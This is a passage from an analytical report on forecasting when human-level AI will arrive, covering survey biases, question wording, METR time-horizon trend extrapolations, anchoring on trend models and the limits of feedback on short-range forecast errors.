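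People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on these one-year questions as those who expected it later. So a good record on them is little help in choosing between experts who disagree about the long run. These experts may agree about next year's scores but disagree about how well those scores measure progress towards human-level AI.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a clearer example of overestimation. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 12 months after publication would happen after about 18 months, six months later than predicted.

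The figure combines some very different results:

- The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20bn, slightly more than the predicted $18bn.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500bn in October, and the scenario had placed this in June.
- Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central version of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

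The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged by category and got 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the authors consider less central.

Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%. The new calculation left out some old predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. Removing a prediction that had badly overshot would raise the average by itself, so the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that progress caught up with the scenario.

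A scenario can also differ from its authors' best guess. *AI 2027* features a superhuman AI programmer in March 2027, but co-author Eli Lifland's median forecast for that milestone was 2030. The 65% therefore measures how far events lagged behind the scenario, not the error in Lifland's own forecast.

One forecaster's errors about AI capabilities changed direction within about a year. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster reviewed predictions made in December 2024 for 2025 and found them somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. The forecaster's January 2026 predictions about AI's software skills seemed much too conservative by the next month, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Lowering the 2026 benchmark forecasts to correct for the 2025 errors would have made them worse.

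### How expected dates for human-level AI have moved

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast from the 2016 survey reached a 50% chance in 2061, and the one from the 2023 survey reached it in 2047 (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The wait until the 50% date therefore fell from 45 years to 24, although only seven years had passed.

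Forecast dates for particular milestones moved the other way between 2016 and 2022, by a median of three years. Dates for three hard milestones moved sharply earlier, including by 29 years for proving publishable new theorems. These changes may partly reflect who answered, because only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016.

Other groups gave quite different dates, even when forecasting at the same time. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares forecasts from October 31, 2022. The Metaculus median was 2028 for a weak form of general AI and 2040 for a stronger one. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast a system with requirements between these two, so if they had agreed with Metaculus, their date would have been between 2028 and 2040. The tournament's experts said 2046 and its superforecasters 2060.

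In 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and superforecasters gave 2047. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. This definition leaves out most physical work, so the dates aren't directly comparable with those from AI Impacts.

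The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. An overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to a 50/80 = 62.5% chance under that assumption. The experts' median dates were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the adjusted date is about 2057, seven years later than the headline figure.

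### What revisions can reveal

Researchers needn't wait for human-level AI to look for signs of bias, because they can also examine how forecasters change their minds. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will have some capability by 2040. She expects next year's research to raise this to 70% if it goes well and lower it to 30% if it goes badly, and she thinks it has a 25% chance of going well. Her average forecast next year will be

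0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

which is her forecast today. If the average came to 50%, she would already have a reason to say 50%. An unbiased forecaster's revisions should therefore average zero, and nobody should be able to predict from what she knows now which way they will go on average.

Forecasts needn't go up as often as down. In this example, the forecaster will lower her forecast three times out of four, but by only a third as much as she would raise it the other time.

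Forecast dates can move in one direction for years without any bias. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 2.3% chance of reaching human level in any given year, regardless of how many years have passed. Her median date will always be about 30 years away, so it will move one year later with each year that passes without human-level AI. It will become sharply earlier only in the year AI reaches human level. Alexander describes "Platt's Law", a joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. He suspects that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable. He may well be right, but a receding date isn't proof of it.

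Probabilities for a fixed date allow a better test, but a few revisions are still weak evidence. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* lengthened their timelines during 2025 and then shortened them in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The project says it had told readers to expect updates in both directions. Its reasons for the earlier dates included impressive new models and faster growth in time horizons.

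Surveying more forecasters adds less evidence of bias than it seems to. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. They had all seen the same nine months of AI news, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to 264 independent ones. If their forecasts rise again every year, the case for bias will be much stronger.

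The size of revisions can also reveal a problem. The uncertainty in a probability p can be measured as p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. At 40%, it is 0.24. At either 70% or 30%, it is 0.21, so the forecaster in the example expects to lose 0.03 of it next year. Her average squared revision is also 0.03:

0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03

These two figures should match for any unbiased forecaster. A forecaster who goes from 40% to 70%, then 30%, then 60% has squared revisions that add up to 0.34, but she ends exactly as uncertain as she started. If she keeps doing this, she is probably overreacting to news. The AI Futures Project was asked whether another year of data should make its forecast less uncertain, and answered that on average it should, though the uncertainty could easily rise in any one year.

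### How wording changes the answer

The revision test compares a forecaster's answers at different times, but researchers can also compare answers to differently worded questions asked at the same time. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half the respondents gave the number of years until AI had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The other half gave the chance that AI would reach it within set numbers of years. The survey also described human-level AI in two ways, as machines doing every task or every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Adamczewski reports the median answers.

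| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Respondents who gave dates put a 50% chance on AI doing every task within 20 years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at only 30%, and their median didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Asking for probabilities produced later forecasts throughout the survey, so anyone comparing two surveys should check that they used the same kind of question.

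The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. An occupation consists of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks. But the combined forecasts from 2016 put it 77 years later (2138 against 2061), and those from 2023 put it 63 years later (2110 against 2047). Alexander suggests that many respondents had never thought about the question in these terms and formed an opinion on the spot.

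Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake with probabilities. In a survey afterwards, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The median expert gave 16% and 10%. The later deadline includes all the earlier years, so its probability can't be lower.

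Asking forecasters what other people will think, instead of what will happen, can cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. A reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the blogger titotal explained how this kind of framing had led to an error in reporting another question. The institute revised its report.

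Contradictory answers prove that something is wrong, but not which answer is wrong. The difference between two errors is

(first forecast − outcome) − (second forecast − outcome) = first forecast − second forecast

The outcome cancels out, so the gap is the same whatever happens. The table shows the errors in the 2023 dates for three hypothetical outcomes, assuming for simplicity that AI masters every task and every occupation in the same year.

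| Year it happens | Error of the "tasks" date (2047) | Error of the "occupations" date (2110) |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 12 years too late | 75 years too late |
| 2078 | 31 years too early | 32 years too late |
| 2120 | 73 years too early | 10 years too early |

On this assumption, at least one of the dates must be wrong by more than 31 years, but the survey can't show which one or in which direction. The researchers' record on benchmarks is some reason to favour the earlier date. But Rethink Priorities doubts that accuracy on near-term questions reveals much about accuracy on long-term ones.

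Adamczewski combines researchers' answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, with a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He finds that people have quoted the task date far more widely than the occupation date, which makes researchers seem to expect human-level AI sooner than their full answers imply. The combined forecast represents those answers better, but 2073 is still a compromise between two inconsistent answers. Correcting it for bias would also require knowing whether it is too early or too late.

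## Can trend models help experts estimate AI timelines?

We can show experts a trend model without knowing which way they err, so AI experts could use one now, long before we can check their forecasts of human-level AI. Extending a trend is a sensible start for questions about the next year or two, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete. But it gets experts only part of the way to a forecast of human-level AI, and equally defensible ways of extending the trend give answers years apart.

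### Experts and models in energy forecasting

Energy costs are a useful comparison because some expert forecasts of them are old enough to check. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts from various past years with the 2019 costs of six technologies. The six were nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

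The experts had answered structured surveys. Each of the four models extended past costs using either Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, or Moore's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage each year. For example, under Wright's law, if a panel costs $100 and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, it will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

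The models' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts, because they could compare only a few related technologies, over ten years at most.

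The median forecasts from both the models and the experts were also higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies, probably because policies and markets changed the energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect. A model that overestimates costs can only partly correct an expert's overestimate.

The models' ranges may be more useful to experts than their medians. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) widened people's ranges without a model in a pilot study for *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*. Forecasters briefed on the policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology's future gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. A similar briefing for AI experts might cover electricity supply, chip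 exports and regulation. But wider ranges are better only if they contain the truth more often, and Savage and colleagues say only that they believe their approach might improve forecasts.

Battery prices are an extreme case of expert pessimism. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. The paper recommends instead extending the 28% fall in cost with each doubling of production and the 60% annual growth in production. It projects a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050.

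That projection must assume that production growth slows sharply. If both trends continued, production would grow 60% a year and double about every 18 months, so the price would fall by 20% a year and reach about 30 cents by 2050. A price of $27 takes only four more doublings in 26 years. The projected price therefore depends mostly on when growth slows, and past data can establish a trend very precisely without containing any information about when it will end.

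Trends can also help temper expert forecasts that are too optimistic. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, estimate that the cost of conventional geothermal plants has risen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity. But the International Energy Agency's 2024 report, which relied on expert judgment, projected that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. The experts may still be right, because much of their optimism depends on new drilling methods that don't appear in the historical data.

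Mueller and colleagues also used experts, but interviewed 51 specialists about why costs had risen. They then used expert ratings of the new methods' characteristics to judge whether those methods would depart from the old trend, and concluded that a rapid worldwide fall in costs was unlikely. AI experts could similarly judge whether an existing trend will continue, instead of naming a date from scratch.

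### Which AI trends could experts see?

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The 50% horizon was about 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later.

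An expert who consults METR's chart may not see all the latest models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that hosts the chart, METR may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it altogether.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it depends less on any single test, but its points have no everyday meaning. If the index rises 15 points a year, an expert can work out that it will be 30 points higher in two years, but she still has to judge what an AI with that score could do.

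The index is more useful for detecting a change of pace. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describe METR's investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, which left out some unreleased models, was 1.7. Zvi writes that one could argue from public models alone that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

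Outside experts should be careful with the 1.9 figure. METR says that the index may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so other researchers can't verify the conclusion.

To turn any of these trends into a date, a forecaster must also assume the shape of the curve and the level at which AI has the capability in question. The AI Futures Project's timelines model relies on both assumptions.

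### From 16 hours to a working month

METR's early-2026 tasks could reliably measure 50% horizons up to about 16 hours. A skilled person works about 167 hours in a month, and AI that could complete month-long software projects would be much more useful than AI limited to two-day ones. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Going from 16 hours to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.0. The table uses doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the often-quoted four-month figure.

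| Trend | Doubling time | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| Often-quoted pace | 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 30 months |
| Models since 2023, older set of tasks | 165 days | 18 months | 38 months |
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

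If the best model had a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, these trends would reach a working month between March 2027 and March 2028. The choice of starting year alone more than doubles the wait. A long period gives a steadier estimate if progress has kept the same pace throughout, but a short period is more relevant if the pace has changed. We can't tell which is right until several more models come out.

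The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and measured the models again. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the trend line steeper, so the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 even though the models hadn't changed.

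The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That is 3.5 doublings, slightly more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. At four months per doubling, reaching a working month would take 20 months from the bottom of that range and 6 from the top. A trend line averages over many models, so its position is less uncertain than any single model's estimate, but errors that affect all the recent models would not average out.

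*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, makes the same extrapolation more formally. It fits lines to models released since 2019 and since 2023, then refits them to 10,000 random resamples of the models to get a range of dates. The paper cautions that these ranges account for uncertainty from the selection of models but not from METR's choice of tasks. METR's revision suggests that the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

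The study follows METR's rule of leaving out models with measured horizons above 16 hours, which could bias the trend. If several similar models have true horizons near the limit, chance will put some of their measurements above it and some below. Dropping only the high measurements makes the latest models look weaker than they are and flattens the trend line.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling might take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Compared with a constant four-month doubling time, the wait until the horizon reaches a working month falls only from about 14 months to 12, but the wait for a working year falls from 28 to 21. After 40 months, the formula gives an infinite horizon. An expert who sees only the next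 year of this curve would have trouble telling it from a constant trend, even though the two have very different long-run implications.

### What a longer time horizon leaves out

Measuring a month-long horizon would require month-long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, notes that the available tasks take people up to about 30 hours and that going further seems difficult. If METR wanted 50 tasks that each took a month of work (167 hours), with two people attempting each one, the attempts would take 16,700 hours in total, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person.

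The critique also re-scores the models with a method from educational testing, which uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. After rescaling, these ability scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly. But the match is reassuring only within the range of tasks that people have completed. Nobody knows how much harder a month-long task is than a day-long one, so the critique's curve beyond one day is hypothetical. The critique also suggests that human working time may not be the best measure of difficulty in other fields, such as robotics.

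METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

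These results matter for timelines because companies can train AI most easily on work that a computer can check. If judgment improves more slowly than coding, a trend in coding will give dates that are too early for any job that needs both.

Trend estimates also depend on how reliable the AI must be. An AI that fails half the time may be useful to a programmer who checks its work, but it can't replace her. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%. That gap is 3.4 doublings, or more than 13 months at four months each. If both horizons grow at the same rate, an expert who has 80% reliability in mind should expect to wait over a year longer than the 50% trend suggests. Extending the same curve to 99%, assuming the usual logistic shape, gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. Many jobs require this kind of reliability, but nobody has measured the 99% horizon,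 and a few faulty test questions could change the estimate greatly.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He points to data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This evidence is valuable because the tasks were real. However, staff decide which tasks to give an AI, and if they gave it harder or less clearly defined work as it improved, the data would understate its progress. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found faster progress.

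A task length isn't a definition of human-level AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, for example, covers far more than software. An expert could divide her forecast into the wait until AI has a month-long software horizon and the further wait until it meets the full definition. The trend mostly informs the first wait. Suppose her forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4 years for the first wait and 4 years for the second. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(0.4² + 4²) = 4.02 years. A perfect forecast of the first wait would reduce this to 4.00.

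She might reasonably object that the two waits aren't independent, because fast progress on software would probably speed up everything else. If she's right, a trend is more informative than this calculation implies, but how much more depends on how strong she thinks the connection is, and she can't learn that from the trend.

### A trend model that was too slow

Trend models have their own forecasting records, which should affect how much weight experts give them. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the length of problems AI can solve without first writing out its reasoning. In data from 2019 to April 2026, this horizon doubled roughly once a year. The paper's median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

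OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and almost certainly above the 7 minutes the researchers had forecast for 2028. Their trend implied about 3 minutes for September 2026, at most a fifth of the new estimate. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the available problems, but the UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result of 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

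*Think Fast* had reported that its trend was robust, since leaving out any one model or benchmark made little difference to the doubling time. Such checks test whether the trend depends on a few unusual points in the existing data, but they can't show that the next model will be far above it. The paper did give some hints of wider uncertainty. The doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days across different kinds of problem, and adding longer tasks gave an estimate of 319 days, with a range of 155 to 612.

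This model underestimated the speed of progress, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario overestimated it. So experts can't make AI trend models more accurate by always shifting the predicted dates in the same direction.

### Anchoring on one trend

Most laboratory participants gave a model's forecast too little weight. AI experts might give one too much, at least on questions where they have no firm opinion. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide to surveying experts, warns that estimates tend to stay too close to whatever value people start from. Experts who see a chart that reaches a working month in June 2027 can easily use that date as their starting value.

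Details that carry no information can affect forecasts. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* asked people to predict the findings of three economics studies and randomly varied how they entered their answers. Most variations made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the answer slider covered a wider range. A survey whose date slider ends in 2100 might similarly produce later forecasts than one whose slider ends in 2050.

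Adding a range to the trend forecast could make experts anchor on it more strongly. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were generally more likely to follow numerical advice when it came with a confidence interval. The effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice, the width of the interval or whether people knew how the adviser had performed before.

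Ranges can also reduce overconfidence. *Uncertainty Communication*, a study of central banks, found that the public was overconfident about inflation forecasts and that fan charts, which show a widening range around the central forecast, made people's own ranges more realistic. The effect lasted and was particularly strong for charts that covered about 90% of the possible outcomes. The range around an AI trend therefore needs to include uncertainty about the tasks, the fitting period and the shape of the curve. A range that reflects only the choice of models would be too narrow, and it might still make the trend more persuasive.

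Anchoring does more harm to a panel than to a single expert. Suppose the experts on a panel give dates for some capability that are 4 years too late on average, with a standard deviation of 8 years. They all see a trend whose date is 6 years too early, and each moves 80% of the way towards it. Their average error becomes

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−6) = −4

The panel's average forecast is now 4 years too early, so it is no more accurate than before, but the standard deviation has fallen from 8 years to 1.6. Readers would think the experts had good reason to become much more certain. If each expert had moved only 40% of the way, their average error would have been zero, but nobody could have known in advance that 40% was the right amount.

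Trend models may already be influencing experts' estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. These forecasts are less independent than they look, because the experts and market traders can see the models and follow the same news. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be.

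### Showing experts trends without replacing their judgment

Survey organisers can ask experts for their estimates before and after showing them a trend, to see how much each estimate changed. They can also publish both sets of forecasts and later check which was more accurate.

A drawback of this is that experts may cling to their own estimates, as the participants in Lim and O'Connor's experiment did after recording their forecasts first. Harvey instead advises people to start from the model's forecast and adjust it. His advice makes sense for monthly sales, where a model may have years of results behind it, but no model has a comparable record on AI timelines. Keeping the experts' independent estimates therefore seems worth the risk that they will revise them too little. The case for starting from the trend is much stronger for a question about next year's time horizon.

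Showing experts several models makes them less likely to anchor on any one. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies the cost of equipment for making hydrogen, found that equally defensible models gave substantially different projections even when they assumed the same learning rate, and it argues against relying on a single default model. An AI survey could show the 89-day and 196-day trends together, along with versions in which growth speeds up or slows down.

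Experts might choose the trend that fits their existing view. A sceptic can cite the trend since 2019, and an optimist can cite the trend since 2024. Asking them to put a percentage on each trend would at least make them consider the others. They also need to know that the four trends fitted to METR's results share most of their data, so they are far from independent forecasts.

Experts should see each trend model's past errors. De Baets and Harvey found that people could recognise the better models when they saw a visual record of earlier forecasts, but those records were much longer than any AI trend model's. For a new trend, the organisers can create a record by fitting it to older data and checking it against AI models released later, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does. This is a weaker test than a real forecast because the researchers already know how the later AI models performed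 when they choose the method. The miss in *Think Fast* is more informative because it came from a real forecast, though it is only one result.

Asking experts for written reasons is the safeguard that takes the least effort. It improved people's use of a model in Goodwin's experiment, and the environmental health guide recommends it because it helps expose biases. Written reasons can also reveal double counting, as when an expert moves her date earlier because of an impressive new AI model that is already on the chart. But experts can find reasons for almost any date, so written reasons work best when they include a prediction that someone can check within a year or so.

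The three safeguards work well together. An expert could record her estimate, look at several trends with their errors, and then revise the estimate and explain the change. The organisers could also use a formula to average her first estimate with the trends, and check whether her revision was better than the result.

A randomised experiment could test whether this makes AI experts more accurate. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* offers a possible design. It recruited 280 experts from research institutions in the United States and Pakistan to forecast the results of a political trial, and randomly varied whether they learned that a pilot had taken place and that it had found no effect. A version for AI could show some experts no trend, some a single trend, and others several trends with their past errors. Half of each group would record an estimate first. Many AI experts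 already know METR's chart, so even the group shown no trend would have some help, and the experiment would probably understate the effect.

The questions would need to resolve within a year or two, and the experiment would have to run more than once because all the experts would be forecasting the same events. In a year of fast progress, those who had seen the steepest trend would appear to have learned the most.

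## Can feedback on past errors help experts estimate AI timelines?

Feedback on past errors could help experts forecast AI progress over the next year or two, but it helps much less with estimating when human-level AI will arrive. Experts have few independent outcomes to learn from on short-range AI questions, and there is little evidence on whether errors in one-year forecasts resemble errors in twenty-year forecasts.

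### How AI timelines differ from the tasks in the experiments

People learned most from feedback when they had answered many similar questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants answered 200 in every session. An AI expert forecasts only one date for human-level AI. If she gives a new date each year, she is revising the same forecast, and a single event will show how wrong every version was.

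Most participants also learned the outcomes within minutes or weeks. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity asked 172 questions, and three years later the Forecasting Research Institute could score only 38 of them. The next batch can be scored in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record on AGI itself, which makes their forecasts hard to calibrate.

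Old forecasts about other subjects are a poor substitute. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for lessons in forecasts made at least ten years ahead but found little of value, according to the summary in *How feasible is long-range forecasting*. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, the facts needed to check the others could be hard to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecast gave no range or probability, so we can't tell whether the forecaster was overconfident.

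Feedback also helps only if the bias lasts, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022. Their forecasts were far too low, and forecasts in a follow-up contest for 2023 were too low again. The bias apparently lasted long enough to be worth correcting, and seeing one bad miss didn't remove it. But the contests had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the second forecasts would have been even lower without the first surprise.

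The same paper has an example that suggests the opposite. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the best scores rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, then jumped to 87.5%. Just before the jump, an expert who had learned from those four years would have expected a gain of about one point a year.

### Why twenty outcomes can count as three

One strong new AI model can raise the scores on a dozen tests at once. An expert who underestimated that model will be wrong on all of them, so her errors are correlated. If n outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

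(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With independent outcomes it would be σ²/n. The n outcomes therefore carry as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For 20 outcomes with a correlation of 0.3, this is 20/6.7, or about three.

A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but it doesn't require anything extreme. Suppose fast and slow years for AI are equally likely, and each event has a 77% chance of happening in a fast year and a 23% chance in a slow one. Each event then has a 50% chance overall, and any two events in the same year have a correlation of about 0.3.

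The table shows the standard error of the share of events that happen, when each has a 50% chance.

| Questions resolved in one year | Equivalent number of independent questions | Standard error if independent | Standard error with correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Suppose an expert gives each of 20 events a 50% chance and 14 of them (70%) happen. If the events were independent, 70% would be 1.8 standard errors above her forecast, and she might suspect that her probabilities were too low. If each pair of events has a correlation of 0.3, 70% is only 0.7 standard errors above her forecast, which is an ordinary result for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

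Adding more questions about the same year hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent questions. Spreading them over several years helps much more. If different years are independent, four questions a year for five years are worth between 10 and 11 independent questions, compared with three for 20 questions about one year. But the expert has to wait five years, and her bias may change in the meantime.

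The 2022 tournament shows how much the correlation can matter. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. If the four results were independent, these forecasts implied a probability of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. If a single cause produced them all, the probability could have been as high as 2.3%. The forecasters did badly in either case, but they made one serious misjudgment if the results shared a cause, whereas their whole approach was hopeless if the results were independent.

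### Using short-range errors to revise long-range dates

Even a short record of past errors might be useful if experts could apply it to questions they can't yet check. The usual proposal is to have experts forecast AI progress over the next year, show them their errors, and let them revise their dates for human-level AI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls more broadly for tournaments that hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy while trying out ways to advance long-term debates. Some of the data already exists, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel in its 2026 survey about AGI timelines and about what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year.

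The proposal makes most sense when both forecasts depend on the same assumption. Suppose an expert believes that time horizons double every eight months and uses this for both her December forecast and her long-range date. If they turn out to double every four months, she has a specific reason to change both. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) is a rough example of this approach. It is one of a series of regular updates that revise long-range dates as new evidence comes in, using a model that originally relied on METR's time horizons.

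But an error over two years doesn't determine how far to move a date twenty years away. Suppose that in 2024 an expert expected human-level AI in 2046, and that AI then advanced twice as fast as she expected for two years. By 2026, AI has made four of the 22 years of progress she thought it needed, leaving 18. The table shows what happens under three assumptions about the pace after 2026.

| Pace after 2026 | Human-level AI arrives | Error if she keeps 2046 | Error if she moves to 2035 |
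|---|---|---|---|
| Twice what she expected | 2035 | 11 years too late | None |
| What she expected | 2044 | 2 years too late | 9 years too early |
| Half what she expected | 2062 | 16 years too early | 27 years too early |

The two years of fast progress have brought the date forward by only two years. Any further change depends on whether the fast pace continues. Moving her forecast to 2035 fully corrects her error if the fast pace continues, but makes the forecast much worse if progress returns to the pace she first expected. If she thinks these two cases are equally likely and dismisses the third, a date around 2040 is a reasonable compromise.

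The calculation also assumes that benchmarks are a good measure of progress towards human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda drawn up with the help of forecasting experts, warns that they are often poor proxies for what people can do on complex tasks. If companies train their models on work that resembles the benchmarks, an expert could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about everything else. The experts rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important of the possible research questions, with an average of 4.62 on a scale of 1 to 5. Whether near-term progress can validate longer-range forecasts before they resolve is still an open question, according to the agenda.

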